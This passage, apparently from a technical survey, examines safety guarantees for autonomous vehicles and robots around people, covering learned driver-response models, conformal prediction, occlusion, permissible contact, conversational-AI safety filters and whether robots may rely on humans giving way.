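In *Learning Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts from Demonstrations* (2022), Leung, Veer and colleagues learned the assumed responses from data for two cars on a highway. They assume that sensible drivers never get into a position where they can no longer avoid a collision, so the recorded actions of these drivers should show how closely and how fast they are willing to approach another car.

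The method starts with an ellipse around the car. If Δx and Δy are the distances to the other car along and across the road, then

D = (Δx/5.4)² + (Δy/2.4)² − 1

is zero on the ellipse and positive outside it. In the version that worked best, the drivers' actions have to satisfy

D̈ + (p₁ + p₂)·Ḋ + p₁p₂·D ≥ 0.

The dots stand for rates of change. The drivers' steering and acceleration enter through D̈, and p₁ and p₂ determine how late they may react. For example, if D were simply the gap in metres to a slower car ahead, and the gap were closing at 5 metres per second, then with p₁ and p₂ both equal to 1, the condition would require no braking at 20 metres, but at 8 metres the closing speed would have to fall by at least 2 m/s². With both equal to 2, drivers could wait until the gap was 4.5 metres before having to brake that hard.

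Leung and colleagues choose p₁ and p₂ so that the recorded actions satisfy the condition as narrowly as possible. Very large values would fit any recording but exclude almost nothing. The method needs no recordings of crashes, which are rare. The data came from traffic weaving, the lane-swapping task described earlier. Because a real car cannot observe another driver's pedals and steering wheel, the researchers trained a neural network to predict these actions and used the worst value within three standard deviations of its average prediction.

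They then solved the worst-case game with the condition added. In an ordinary game, the player who moves second benefits from seeing the other's move. But when both players must jointly satisfy a condition, the second has to make up for what the first has done. If the person moved second, the robot could drive recklessly and count on the person to compensate. Leung and colleagues therefore let the person move first, with any action that still leaves the robot some way to satisfy the condition.

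The next table compares the results over a grid of states with speeds of 15 to 30 metres per second, looking two seconds ahead.

| Assumed behavior | Unsafe states | Unsafe only under this assumption | Unsafe only in the worst-case model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any action (worst case) | 10.92% | – | – |
| Learned condition | 9.77% | 0.15% | 1.30% |
| Both brake fully without steering | 11.92% | 2.52% | 1.52% |
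| Both keep their speed and direction | 12.22% | 2.79% | 1.49% |

The learned condition makes the unsafe region about a tenth smaller. Most of the visible difference is at the sides. The worst-case model counts a car driving alongside in the next lane as dangerous because its driver could swerve, but drivers in the recordings rarely did so. The two fixed assumptions rule out states from which the robot could have escaped by swerving, and accept states in which a hostile driver could force a crash.

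Leung and colleagues also calculated V for recorded traffic on the US 101 highway in Los Angeles, which contained no collisions. With the learned condition, V was 4.17 at the median and −0.37 at the most dangerous moment, compared with 4.04 and −0.38 in the worst-case model. The data therefore relaxed the robot's estimate mainly where there was little danger. Both minimum values were negative, so both methods marked at least one moment as unsafe even though no collision followed.

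A designer could not simply use this learned set as B. Drivers with plenty of room accelerate, so the set includes acceleration, and a stopped car would no longer count as being in a resting state. The recordings also show people who still had a safe plan, while B concerns what people do when they have none left. Learning that would require recordings of emergencies, such as the near-crashes in SHRP 2. A driver may always do something the recordings do not contain. Leung and colleagues acknowledge that this invalidates the assurance, and suggest adding a separate detector for unusual behavior.

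### Revising the set while the robot watches

Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, build such a check into the safety calculation. They model the encounter as a game between a leader, who acts first, and a follower, who accommodates the leader. The person may be either. The probability that the person chooses a particular course of action is proportional to

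e^(β × reward),

where the reward combines speed, comfort, progress, staying on the intended path and avoiding collisions, with weights learned from recorded driving. If β is large, the person nearly always picks the best course. If β is close to zero, all courses are about equally likely and the model predicts almost nothing. A low β therefore serves as a sign that the model does not fit this driver.

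Suppose a robot is about to enter a roundabout as another car comes round.

1. The robot starts with six hypotheses: the driver leads or follows, and β is 0.1, 1 or 20.
2. It compares the last two seconds of driving with what each hypothesis predicted, and updates the probabilities of the hypotheses by Bayes' rule.
3. It uses the updated probabilities to predict the driver's possible courses over the next two seconds, and discards those with a probability of 0.001 or less.
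4. It finds the lowest and highest acceleration and turning rate in the remaining courses. H becomes everything between these limits.
5. It looks up the unsafe region for this H in a bank of regions calculated in advance. If the two cars are at the edge of the region, a safety controller takes over. Otherwise the robot carries on with its plan.

If the driver slows down, "follower" becomes the likely role, H shrinks to actions that make room, and the robot enters the roundabout. If the driver is too distracted to pay attention to the robot, their actions fit neither role. The probability then shifts to β = 0.1, H grows to include almost anything the car can do, and the robot returns to the worst-case model.

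This can happen quickly. Suppose, as a simplification, that the driver has two options, one worth one unit of reward more than the other in either role, and that the robot initially considers the three values of β equally likely. If the driver takes the worse option once, the probability that β is 20 drops from a third to about three in a billion. The driver would then have to take the better option about 60 times in a row before 20 was again more likely than 1. The robot therefore loses confidence in the driver much faster than it regains it, which is safer than the reverse.

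Tian and colleagues ran 20 simulated encounters for each combination of road and driver. The table gives the override rate, which measures how much of the time the safety controller was in charge.

| Simulated driver | Roundabout, worst case | Roundabout, adaptive | Highway, worst case | Highway, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaves as modelled | 23.3 | 4.7 | 28.3 | 9.2 |
| Behaves roughly as modelled | 29.8 | 7.3 | 43.2 | 17.4 |
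| Distracted | 42.1 | 41.7 | 64.8 | 62.3 |

The robot never collided in any of these tests, although 20 runs without a collision are compatible with a collision rate of up to 14%. The method needs both the confidence estimate and the game model. When Tian and colleagues removed the confidence estimate and trusted the game model completely, the robot collided with the distracted driver in a quarter of the encounters. When they kept the estimate but used a model in which people ignore the robot, the robot never collided but intervened about as often as with the worst-case model.

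They also replayed 200 encounters from recorded traffic. The adaptive method flagged fewer as unsafe than the worst-case model did, but human drivers still came closer to each other than the adaptive method would have allowed.

### When the set widens too late

The robot can widen the set of assumed responses only after the driver has done something surprising, and by then it may no longer have the room that the wider set requires. In the earlier example, the robot drives at 20 metres per second, its backup action is braking at 4 m/s², and the driver behind it needs a second to respond. If the robot believes that this driver will brake at 3.5 m/s² or harder, it may merge 27 metres in front of them. If it then finds that they may brake at only 2.5 m/s², it needs 50 metres, so the state is no longer recoverable under the new set. If the robot now brakes and the driver responds at 2.5 m/s²,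 they hit the robot at a relative speed of about 9.5 metres per second.

The robot could require every state to remain recoverable even if the set of assumed responses widened at the next step. It would then have to keep almost the full 50 metres from the start, so it would gain almost nothing from trusting the driver.

The tests do not cover this problem well. The simulated distracted driver was distracted throughout, so the robot had time to detect this. A driver who makes room at first and then looks down at a phone would be harder to handle. Ten seconds of courteous driving is also good evidence that someone will let the robot in, but it is little evidence of the condition of their brakes or how quickly they react in an emergency, which the guarantee depends on. It is therefore safer to use the robot's observations for ordinary planning and to leave B wide enough for drivers the robot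 has no information about.

### Assuming that drivers obey the rules

Traffic rules are another way to restrict what people may do. *Set-based prediction* computes all the space that another car could occupy, then removes the parts it could reach only by breaking the law. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) demonstrates this on a road with a no-passing sign. The paper encloses the set of all lawful movements, because cutting out only the forbidden area would leave places beyond it that the car could have reached only by driving through it.

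A robot can stop assuming that a driver will follow a rule once it sees that driver break it. If a car crosses a solid line, for example, the robot adds the far side of the line back to the area it predicts that car could enter. This is easier to explain than the method of Tian and colleagues and, unlike that method, needs no model of what the driver wants. But the robot either keeps the assumption in full or drops it, so it still assumes that a clearly inattentive driver will follow the rule until the driver breaks one.

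Drivers often break traffic rules. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) turned German motorway rules into logical formulas, checked them against recorded traffic and found violations to varying degrees. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) found that drivers in Waymo's recordings frequently departed from the speed limit, and that their violations of the safe-distance rule were larger. A robot that drops these rules whenever somebody breaks them will therefore often be close to the worst-case model in ordinary traffic.

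*Multi-Predictor Fusion* (2023) ranks driving rules instead of treating them as all-or-nothing. Its predicted drivers may break a minor rule, such as the speed limit, to keep a more important one, such as not colliding. This predicts real people's behavior better but no longer sets a firm boundary on what they will do.

The first violation can also be the dangerous one. *Real-Time Capable Decision Making for Autonomous Driving Using Reachable Sets* (2023) gives the example of a car that illegally cuts in front of the robot, after which the robot cannot keep a safe distance at all times. By then it is too late to drop the violated rule from the robot's assumptions or to widen a learned set.

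### What statistical coverage guarantees cover

A learned set can come with a stated probability that it contains the next person's response. The usual technique is *conformal prediction*, which doesn't assume a bell curve or any other particular distribution. To apply it to the backup set B, the designer would record the emergency braking of 99 drivers and use the weakest as the minimum for B. If the next driver comes from the same population, each of the 100 drivers, including the next one, is equally likely to brake the weakest, so there is a 99% chance that the next driver brakes at least as hard as the minimum.

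This 99% is an average over all the samples of 99 drivers that the designer might have recorded. To be 95% confident that one particular sample gives 99% coverage, the designer needs 299 drivers, the same number as in a trial without failures. The percentage also does not limit how badly the remaining 1% of drivers do. They may brake slightly less hard than the minimum, or not at all. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) points out that a conformal set need not be close to the full set of what can happen.

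Methods published in 2025 and 2026 apply conformal prediction mostly to where people will move, rather than to how they respond in an emergency, and their guarantees last for different lengths of time. In *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control*, Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues (2026) choose a robot's safety margin to allow for errors in predicting what people will do. They measure the effect of these errors beforehand in simulated encounters and train a neural network to pick the margin from the current situation, including the distance to the person. Their theorem covers a single time step. A run in their test with one pedestrian had 80 steps, so a 1% chance of failure at each step would mean a 55% chance of at least one failure during the run if the steps were independent. The theorem also requires an extra margin that the published algorithm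 appears to leave out.

In simulated crowds, with a model of pedestrians trained on real recordings, the robot using this method collided in 3% of runs and reached its goal in 85%. With a controller that ignored the uncertainty, it collided in 39% of runs. With a controller that used a fixed margin, it collided in 10% and reached its goal in only 32%. Gonzales and colleagues acknowledge that the robot missed its 99% safety target, and that the method will do worse if people behave differently from the training data.

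Some methods recalibrate continually as new data arrive. Cherenson and Panagou (2026) note in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* that one such method guarantees coverage only as a long-run average. A robot could meet a long-run target of 99% and still be wrong in every emergency if emergencies made up less than 1% of its time.

All these percentages depend on new encounters resembling the recorded ones. *When Environments Shift* (2026) lists traffic density, visibility and social norms among the things that can change, and concludes that a designer cannot then simply reuse the old data. The robot causes one such change itself, because people react to how it drives. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, deal with this by changing the robot's behavior gradually. After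 each batch of encounters they measure q, the distance from the predicted path that covers the required share of pedestrians. The distance r that the robot allows for next time must satisfy

r_new ≥ q + κ·|r_new − r_old|,

where κ limits how strongly a change in r, and hence in the robot's driving, can affect people's movements. If the robot has been allowing 2 metres, the measured distance is 1 metre and κ is 0.5, it may go down to 1.33 metres but not yet to 1.

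In a simulation of a car and a pedestrian who moves away from it, this kept coverage at the 90% target over whole five-second encounters. When the researchers recalibrated without the correction, coverage fell to almost zero in the early rounds. The guarantee requires a safe starting distance and a known limit on how strongly people react, and that limit is itself an assumption about people. A 90% target per encounter would also be far too low for a road.

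Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, aim much higher. The shield for robot arms described earlier allows for a person moving at up to 2 metres per second in any direction. They replace this with conformal sets, predicted from camera images, whose median volume is 7.6 times smaller. They calculate, with 99.999% confidence, that there will be fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours:

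failures per hour = checks per hour × P(prediction misses) × P(contact, given a miss).

The arm makes 900,000 checks an hour, and the bound on the second factor is 1.3%, so the predictions could miss up to 11,700 times an hour. The result depends on fewer than one in ten billion misses leading to contact. Thumm and colleagues obtained that last factor by replaying the missed predictions with the person at random places within 10 metres of the robot. That factor would be much larger for somebody who works right beside the arm.

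The paper describes the bound as necessary but not sufficient for the safety level usually required of such robots, and states that it holds only under the test conditions. The bound also rests on recordings of only two people, one for all the test movements and the other for the movements used to calibrate the sets.

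## Situations in which no backup action is left

Inala and colleagues' guarantee covers one robot and one person, starting from a state in which both can stop safely. Real encounters often involve more people, and some begin when somebody steps out from behind a van. When a person cannot move away or the robot cannot stop, the robot may have no emergency action that is safe for everyone.

### Caught between an obstacle and a follower

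Suppose a robot drives at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle 40 metres ahead, with no room to swerve. A person follows 10 metres behind at the same speed and brakes at 3 m/s² as soon as the robot does.

The robot has to brake at 20²/(2 × 40) = 5 m/s² or more to stop before the obstacle. The person needs 66.7 metres to stop, so they avoid hitting the robot only if the robot travels at least 56.7 metres before stopping, which requires braking at 3.5 m/s² or less. No braking rate meets both conditions.

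If the robot brakes at 5 m/s², the person behind hits it after about three seconds, at a relative speed of 6.3 m/s. If it brakes at 3.5 m/s² to protect that person, it hits the obstacle at 11 m/s. If the obstacle doesn't move, the robot stops instantly and the person hits it at 10 m/s, so braking gently is worse even for the person behind.

Varying the braking along the way doesn't help either, because the obstacle is only 50 metres in front of the person. Ignoring the length of the robot, there is a way out only if

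gap ahead + gap behind ≥ distance the person needs to stop.

A program that checks the robot against one neighbour at a time, such as Yang and colleagues' shield, can miss this. The robot can avoid the obstacle by braking at 5 m/s² and the person by braking at 3 m/s², so each check finds a solution, but the robot cannot brake at both rates at once.

The backup-action constraint is less prone to this problem because it tests a single backup action r*. The gaps that r* requires ahead and behind always add up to at least the person's stopping distance. A designer who extends the shield to several people must therefore use the same r* in every check, rather than gentle braking for followers and hard braking for obstacles.

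Even then, separate checks leave out the effects that people have on each other. The tailgater from the earlier examples drives 5 metres behind the robot and can brake at 8 m/s². If the robot brakes at 4 m/s², the tailgater has 55 metres in which to stop, which is more than enough. But if a lorry that can brake at only 3 m/s² is 10 metres behind the tailgater, it needs 66.7 metres to stop and has at most 65, so the tailgater must either hit the robot or be hit by the lorry. The tailgater no longer has a safe plan, and the assumptions then require only that they take some action from the backup set B. If they brake at 3 m/s², they hit the robot. The lorry therefore removes the protection that the theorem gave the tailgater, even though it never comes near the robot.

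### How a tailgater can trap the robot

The robot cannot always avoid states in which it has no backup action left, because the person behind it controls one of the two gaps, the one between them. Suppose the robot is driving round a long bend at 20 metres per second, can see 40 metres ahead, and its backup action is to brake at 5 m/s². It can stop within the distance it can see, and a person 30 metres behind it is far enough back. The person then closes the gap to 10 metres.

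The shield now makes the robot brake. But if the person stays 10 metres behind, they can't stop within the available 50 metres until both cars have slowed to 17.3 metres per second. If an obstacle comes into view before then, the robot has no backup action left, even though it has satisfied the constraint throughout.

This cannot happen with a person who meets the assumptions. Such a person moves up that close only with a plan that is safe against r*, so they must be ready to brake much harder than 3 m/s². The robot can run out of backup actions when the tailgater has overestimated their brakes or their attention. The theorem does not apply to that encounter, but a designer can still reduce the risk by making the robot slow down early when somebody follows closely and the view ahead is short.

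### What a joint check or a shared protocol can guarantee

A joint check includes everyone nearby in the state and tests r* against every combination of their backup actions. This can be quick because each driver's possible positions depend only on that driver's braking, so ten cars require ten sets of positions, not a calculation for every combination. If the check passes and everyone takes an action from B, the robot will not collide with any of them.

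The designer still has to decide whether collisions between other people count as unsafe. Suppose two drivers behind the robot travel at 20 metres per second, and each may brake at anything from 3 to 8 m/s². They would need to be at least 41.7 metres apart for every combination of braking rates to be safe, and drivers in ordinary traffic are often closer than that. If the check counts a crash between them as unsafe, the robot will keep braking because of a gap it doesn't control, but if the check ignores such crashes, the robot may cause a pile-up behind it and still count as safe.

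A protocol that binds every driver solves this, because each driver must keep the gap in front of them. Under the protocol of Cai and colleagues, a tailgater may not move up, and the proof covers collisions between any two cars.

However, the proof assumes that there are no stationary obstacles on any square where cars can drive and that no road has more than two lanes in one direction. The protocol therefore keeps drivers from trapping each other, but it doesn't cover obstacles such as a crate that falls off a lorry 40 metres ahead.

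### A robot that waits for ever

A robot that never moves satisfies the backup-action constraint, and the shield may keep any robot still by rejecting every action its controller proposes.

This could happen at a busy junction. Suppose the robot has to merge into traffic moving at 20 metres per second. With the earlier figures for a robot that brakes at 4 m/s² and a driver who takes a second to respond, it needs 36.7 metres behind it and 25 metres in front, or about 66 metres including its own length. If the cars keep a two-second gap, which is 40 metres at this speed, the robot waits until the traffic thins out.

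Safety proofs therefore need a separate proof of progress, which computer scientists call *liveness*. Cai and colleagues point out that their safety theorem would hold even if all the cars stopped forever, and they also prove that every car eventually reaches its destination. This second proof requires all the assumptions of the safety proof and one more about the amount of traffic.

The additional assumption excludes deadlock. On a grid of streets, cars can fill a loop around a block so that each waits for the one in front, and none of them can move. If M is the number of squares in the smallest such loop, not counting intersections, and N is the number of cars in the whole road network, the theorem requires

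N < M − 1.

If the smallest loop has 24 squares, the entire city can have at most 22 cars. The limit is this low because all the cars could end up in the same loop.

The rest of the proof works backwards from the exits. Cars on a road that leads out of the network can eventually leave, so the roads that feed into it also clear, and so on. A car that has to change lanes eventually gets its turn, because its priority rises while it waits. The traffic lights must also stay red long enough for waiting cars to change lanes.

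In simulations with more cars than the theorem allows, Cai and colleagues saw no deadlocks. After 250 time steps, 77% of the cars had reached their destinations on a straight road, 36% on a grid of small city blocks and 43% on a grid of large ones. Because new cars kept entering during the runs, many of the rest may only have needed more time.

*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* proves progress in a different sense. Its progress theorems state only that in at least one run of the model, the robot reaches its waypoint or passes through the intersection. This shows that the safety rules are not so strict that they leave the robot no way through. But the theorems also hold for a robot that has a way through and never takes it. If other people's movements can also vary between runs, the successful run may be one in which they happen to clear the way.

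Neither result applies to a shielded robot among human drivers. Cai and colleagues rely on everyone following the order of priority, and a proof that some run succeeds does not show that the robot's controller will find it.

### People who come into view too late

The shield checks a state that includes only the people the robot knows about. If a pedestrian is hidden behind a parked van, the shield may accept a speed at which the robot cannot stop in time once the pedestrian appears. The encounter then begins in an unrecoverable state, so the theorem does not apply.

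Ma, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OnCue*, measure how late is too late. Their *reaction window* W is the time between the moment a hidden road user becomes visible and the moment they would collide with a car that ignores them. A car that brakes at rate b from speed v can stop in time if

W ≥ v/2b.

To stop in time, a robot that drives at 10 metres per second and brakes at 4 m/s² must start at least 1.25 seconds away from an obstacle at its current speed, plus the time its sensors and computer need. If it has only half a second, it must already be driving at 4 metres per second or less.

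Ma and colleagues inserted hidden pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles into traffic recorded by Waymo. For each encounter, a program searched a library of up to 1,316 maneuvers for one that would avoid a collision. The car could start its maneuver either when the other road user came into view or earlier, when they would have come into view if the obstructions had been transparent. In encounters the researchers call *Reactive*, the car can still avoid a collision after it sees the other road user. In *Anticipatory* encounters, it can do so only with the earlier view, so by the time the road user is visible, no backup action in the library works.

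Ma and colleagues then tested driving software in these encounters. With the planner PDM-Closed, longer reaction windows reduced collisions with cyclists from 59.1% to 5.5%. LatentDriver, a planner that learned to drive from data, collided more often when the windows were longer, so extra time helps only if the software uses it. When they trained LatentDriver on the safe maneuvers from their search, its collision rate in new Reactive encounters fell by 54.8 percentage points. It also became more hesitant, travelling 12.7 metres less in eight seconds when nobody was hidden.

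In these tests, the hidden road users never brake or step back. This assumption is sensible because someone hidden from the robot often cannot see it either. They have not allowed for r* and have no reason to take an emergency action until it is too late, so the robot has to avoid the collision alone.

Children are a particularly hard case because a parked car hides a small child completely, and a child chasing a ball may keep running when the robot appears. If the robot passes 1.5 metres from a row of parked cars and a child runs out at 3 metres per second, there is half a second to react. Adding continued running to the backup set B would not help, because it would leave no resting states near the child.

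A more practical requirement is passive safety, which means that the robot is standing still before anyone can reach it. The robot then has to drive as though somebody might step out of any place it cannot see into. One controller that Ma and colleagues tested adds imaginary road users in such places. This slows the robot down. With the figures above, it would have to pass every row of parked cars at about 14 km/h, unless it braked harder or kept further away.

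### Allowing harmless contact

A robot cannot keep its distance when its task is to touch somebody. *Provably Safe and Efficient Motion Planning with Uncertain Human Dynamics* (Li, Figueroa and colleagues, 2021) studies a robot arm that helps a person put on a sleeveless jacket. The person's fist is already in the armhole, so they cannot quickly pull away, and the robot has to stay within a few centimetres of their arm. If any contact counts as unsafe, the robot can hardly move.

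They therefore count a state as safe if robot and person are apart or if a collision between them would be harmless. They measure the strength of a collision by

Ω = (1 + e)·|v_robot − v_person| / (1/m_robot + 1/m_person),

where m stands for the masses and e is 0 for a collision without any bounce and 1 for a perfectly elastic one. Ω must stay below a chosen limit. If the moving part of the arm has a mass of 4 kilograms, the person's hand and forearm have a mass of 2 kilograms, and there is no bounce, a limit of 1 allows a relative speed of 0.75 metres per second. The robot can also satisfy the limit by moving along with the person, because only the relative speed matters.

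The planner works much like a shield. It predicts where the person's hand may be, and every plan must end with the robot at rest. If the planner finds no new plan at the next step, the robot completes the old one and stays where it is. Li and colleagues assume that people will not injure themselves on a stationary arm.

The method was tested on one person. When the robot had to stay within 8 centimetres of the person's arm, it finished the task in 29.3 seconds if harmless contact was allowed and in 223.5 seconds if it had to avoid all contact. Avoiding all contact took longer because the robot first had to collect much more data about the person's movements until its predictions were narrow enough. In a simpler simulated task with 15 kinds of human behavior, neither version of the planner caused a harmful collision.

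Their theorem limits the probability of harm over the whole time the robot operates, whereas many similar results limit it only for each time step. But the proof requires very wide margins around the predicted movements. Li and colleagues used narrower margins so that the robot could finish its task, which means the proof doesn't cover the robot they tested. The proof also assumes that people's movements are a fixed, smooth function of where the hand and the robot are.

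Industrial standards for collaborative robots, which work beside people without a fence, also allow either separation or limited contact. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 (2016) describes both. ISO has since moved that content into its main standard for industrial robots.

With *speed and separation monitoring*, the robot must stop before a person can reach it. Unless the robot measures the person's speed, the designer assumes that they walk towards it at 1.6 metres per second the whole time. If the robot moves at 1 metre per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and brakes evenly to a stop over another 0.3 seconds, the person covers 0.64 metres and the robot 0.25. The robot must therefore begin to react at a distance of about 0.9 metres, plus allowances for measurement errors and for how far a person can reach before the sensors detect them.

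With *power and force limiting*, the robot may touch people, but the force and pressure must stay below limits set for each part of the body. Researchers derived these limits from the levels at which people begin to feel pain. The limit is 140 newtons for a hand caught between the robot and a fixed surface, and 280 newtons for a brief impact on a hand that is free to move away.

Li and colleagues' definition suits brief bumps, but it needs a separate limit on steady force to cover trapping. If an arm presses someone against a table and neither moves, the relative speed is zero and so is Ω, however hard the arm presses.

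Neither method in the specification relies on the person to react. This is wise because, as Liu and Tomizuka (2018) explain in *Robot Safe Interaction System for Intelligent Industrial Co-Robots*, a robot arm bolted to the floor cannot get out of the way, so somebody can always collide with it, especially on purpose. They recommend adding collision-avoidance software to mechanical design, motors and low-level control that keep the arm safe when a collision still happens.

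### Robots that cannot simply stop

When a robot arm has trapped somebody's hand, stopping can be the wrong emergency action because it keeps the hand trapped. Li and colleagues mention an alternative in which the motors only support the arm's weight, so a person can push the arm away.

Other robots cannot stop at once at all. A walking robot that freezes in mid-stride falls over. In the simplest model of balance, a robot that moves at speed v with its centre of mass at height h has to put its foot

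v·√(h/g)

ahead of its centre of mass to come to rest, where g is the acceleration of gravity. At 1.5 metres per second and a height of 1 metre, this is about half a metre. The robot's emergency action therefore requires free floor in front of it, which may be just where the person is. If it has no room for the step, it may fall on them.

A shield for such a robot must allow an emergency action made up of several different movements, and a safe end state in which the robot keeps moving. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* allows both. Its backup policy can take a different action in each state, and must reach a set of *invariant states*, from which the policy keeps the robot safe forever. In these states, the robot might stand and constantly correct its balance or, if it is an aircraft, fly in circles.

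A designer can change the backup-action constraint in the same way, by replacing the resting state, which does not change under r* and B, with a set of states that the robot and person never leave while both use their backup actions. The proof still works because it requires only that they remain safe after the k steps the shield has checked.

However, the robot must be able to stay in the set indefinitely. A drone with ten minutes of battery left cannot hover forever, so its backup action has to include a landing, and the shield has to check that the landing place will be free of people.

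### Safety filters for conversational AI

Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, propose a shield, or "safety filter", for AI systems that talk to people. In their example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food, and it suggests putting a bowl in the microwave. The reply is harmless in itself, but the child may choose a metal bowl. A filter that looks ahead would change the reply to specify a microwave-safe bowl.

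Bajcsy and Fisac define failure as the violation of a critical human need instead of a collision. Examples include physical injury, financial ruin, social exclusion and psychological harm. A chatbot often can't observe such harm directly, so the filter uses the system's internal representation z of the situation and is meant to keep z out of states that the system classifies as failures. The value V(z) of a situation means the same as in the worst-case model for two cars, except that a general safety margin replaces the gap and the person may take only allowable actions.

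The designer decides which human actions are allowable. The set may include everything a person could do, or it may exclude reckless behavior, such as doing something the person knows is harmful. The child's action with the metal bowl would still be allowable, because the child may not know about the danger.

Like the shield for cars, the filter replaces any reply after which a fallback policy could not keep the person safe. Bajcsy and Fisac prove that this prevents failures as the system judges them, provided the first situation passes the check and the person takes only allowable actions. The proof requires an accurate prediction of whether the fallback will work. They acknowledge that learned components will probably support only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future.

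In this game, the AI has a fallback action, but the person has nothing comparable to braking. The limits on human actions can rule out recklessness but don't require the person to do anything protective. A designer could add a backup set, for example by assuming that people switch off a microwave when they see sparks. But it would be hard to find one action that works as widely as braking does for cars. Closing the chat doesn't take the bowl out of the microwave or bring back money the user has already spent. Someone who trusts bad advice may also not notice the danger, which is what prompts people to brake.

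The AI's own emergency action is also difficult to choose. Chatbots usually refuse when a request seems dangerous, which is their equivalent of stopping. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, argue that refusing isn't always safe, for example when the AI is steering a car towards an obstacle. They trained a small language model both to recognise danger and to choose a way out. When it steered a simulated car using written descriptions of the scene, it reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. A comparison system that was given the exact positions failed in 13.2%, so many of the model's failures were probably unavoidable.

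In another test, the AI could only give advice, and the driver decided what to do. Pandya and colleagues told the AI which action was safe, so it only had to persuade the driver. With an ordinary driver, its warnings reduced the failure rate from 54.7% to 25.4%. With a driver who listened only to advice that seemed urgent, the rate fell from 67.8% to 57.1%. Another language model played the drivers, so how real people would respond is still unknown.

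## Whether the robot may rely on people giving way

Even if people have a backup action and use it in time, it may be unfair for the robot to count on them. The objection rests on three premises:

1. The constraint permits any robot action after which the person can still avoid a collision with an action from the backup set B.
2. A robot built to reach its goal quickly will use up the room that this leaves.
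3. The person then has to do the avoiding, and is in danger if they fail.

In Inala and colleagues' intersection example, the robot crosses first because a responsible driver would brake slightly to let it through. Their definition does not depend on who has priority.

Suppose a robot waits on a side road, and crossing the main road takes it five seconds. A person on the main road approaches at 20 metres per second, takes a second to respond and then brakes at 3 m/s² or harder. The robot's backup action is to drive out of the intersection before braking. In five seconds the person travels at most 76 metres, so the robot may set off when they are 76 metres away. The person then has to slow from 20 to 8 metres per second. If the robot had waited another four seconds, they could have driven through without slowing.

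The first premise follows from the definition. The second depends on the robot's ordinary controller, since the shield only rejects actions and never makes the robot push ahead. Inala and colleagues tested the shield with an aggressive controller but did not report how hard people braked or how much time they lost, so the results don't show how much of the robot's speed came from people giving way.

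The third premise is mostly true. Passengers in the robot share the danger, but if the robot is empty or the other person is on a bicycle, that person is the one likely to be hurt.

The objection is weaker when the robot merges. Suppose it changes lanes at 20 metres per second in front of a person driving at 30, who responds after 1.4 seconds. If the robot's backup action is to brake at 4 m/s² and the person may brake at only 3 m/s², the constraint requires a gap of 142 metres. This gap is large enough for an emergency stop, so if the robot keeps its speed instead, the person can brake at less than 0.5 m/s² and still stay a second behind it. The constraint provides no such gap at the intersection, because the robot's backup action there is to keep going.

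### Asking only for gentle braking

A designer can reduce the burden by assuming that people brake only gently. The designer does this by adding gentle braking to B while keeping hard braking, because the robot must still be safe behind a driver who brakes hard. The table shows the effect at the intersection if the person speeds up again at 2 m/s² once the robot has gone.

| Weakest braking in B | Person's distance when the robot may set off | Person's speed at the intersection | Time the person loses | Braking needed if they respond a second late |
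|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s² | 76 m | 8 m/s | 3.0 s | 5.3 m/s² |
| 2 m/s² | 84 m | 12 m/s | 1.6 s | 3.6 m/s² |
| 1 m/s² | 92 m | 16 m/s | 0.6 s | 1.8 m/s² |
| None | 100 m | 20 m/s | 0 s | None |

Waiting for another 16 metres of distance is a small change that saves the person 2.4 seconds and makes a late response much easier to correct. But a person who never responds hits the robot in every row except the last, so gentle braking makes the person's task easier without removing the robot's dependence on them.

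Regulators have limited how hard an automated car may make other drivers brake. For example, UN Regulation No. 157 sets a cap of 3 m/s² for ordinary lane changes. It also requires the car to aim not to make an approaching driver slow down at all, particularly when the lane change isn't urgent. For a lane change during an emergency stop, the car should aim to keep the other driver's deceleration below 3.7 m/s².

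These limits concern routine slowing and do not replace the constraint. In the merging example, a gap of 51 metres satisfies the ordinary rule: 14 for the 1.4 seconds before the person brakes, 17 while they slow to the robot's speed, and 20 for the one-second gap that must remain. If the robot then had to stop, 51 metres would be far too short for a person who brakes at 3 m/s².

### Courteous planning

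Another remedy is to make the robot count other people's inconvenience as a cost. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, have the robot choose the plan that minimises

C_self + λ · max(0, C_person − C_alternative).

C_self is the robot's own cost, which covers safety, speed, comfort and progress. C_person is the other driver's cost under the robot's plan, and C_alternative is what that cost would have been in a better situation. The weight λ sets how much the difference between C_person and C_alternative adds to the robot's total cost. Making the other driver better off than in the alternative does not lower that total. Sun and colleagues justify this with the finding from psychology that people weigh losses more heavily than gains.

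The inconvenience a courteous robot causes can be measured against three alternatives: the robot is absent, the robot does everything it can to help, or the robot carries on as before. The choice of alternative can determine who goes first. In one simulation, a person wants to turn right onto a road as the robot approaches from the left. If the alternative is an absent or a helpful robot, the courteous robot slows down and lets the person turn. If the alternative is a robot that keeps its speed, the person would have had to wait anyway, so the courteous robot causes no extra inconvenience by going first. A designer therefore has to decide what the person is entitled to before the robot can be courteous.

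In a simulated left turn, a robot without the courtesy term turned at once and forced an oncoming driver to brake, while a robot with the term waited for the driver to pass. When changing lanes, the robot left a larger gap as λ increased, and sometimes merged behind the human driver instead of in front.

Because the shield works with any ordinary controller, a designer can add courtesy without affecting the safety proof. But the result depends on λ, which Sun and colleagues admit is hard to set. Suppose only delay counts in the example of the robot on the side road. When the person is 76 metres away, waiting delays the robot by 3.8 seconds, while going first delays the person by 3 seconds. The robot goes if λ = 1 but waits if λ = 2.

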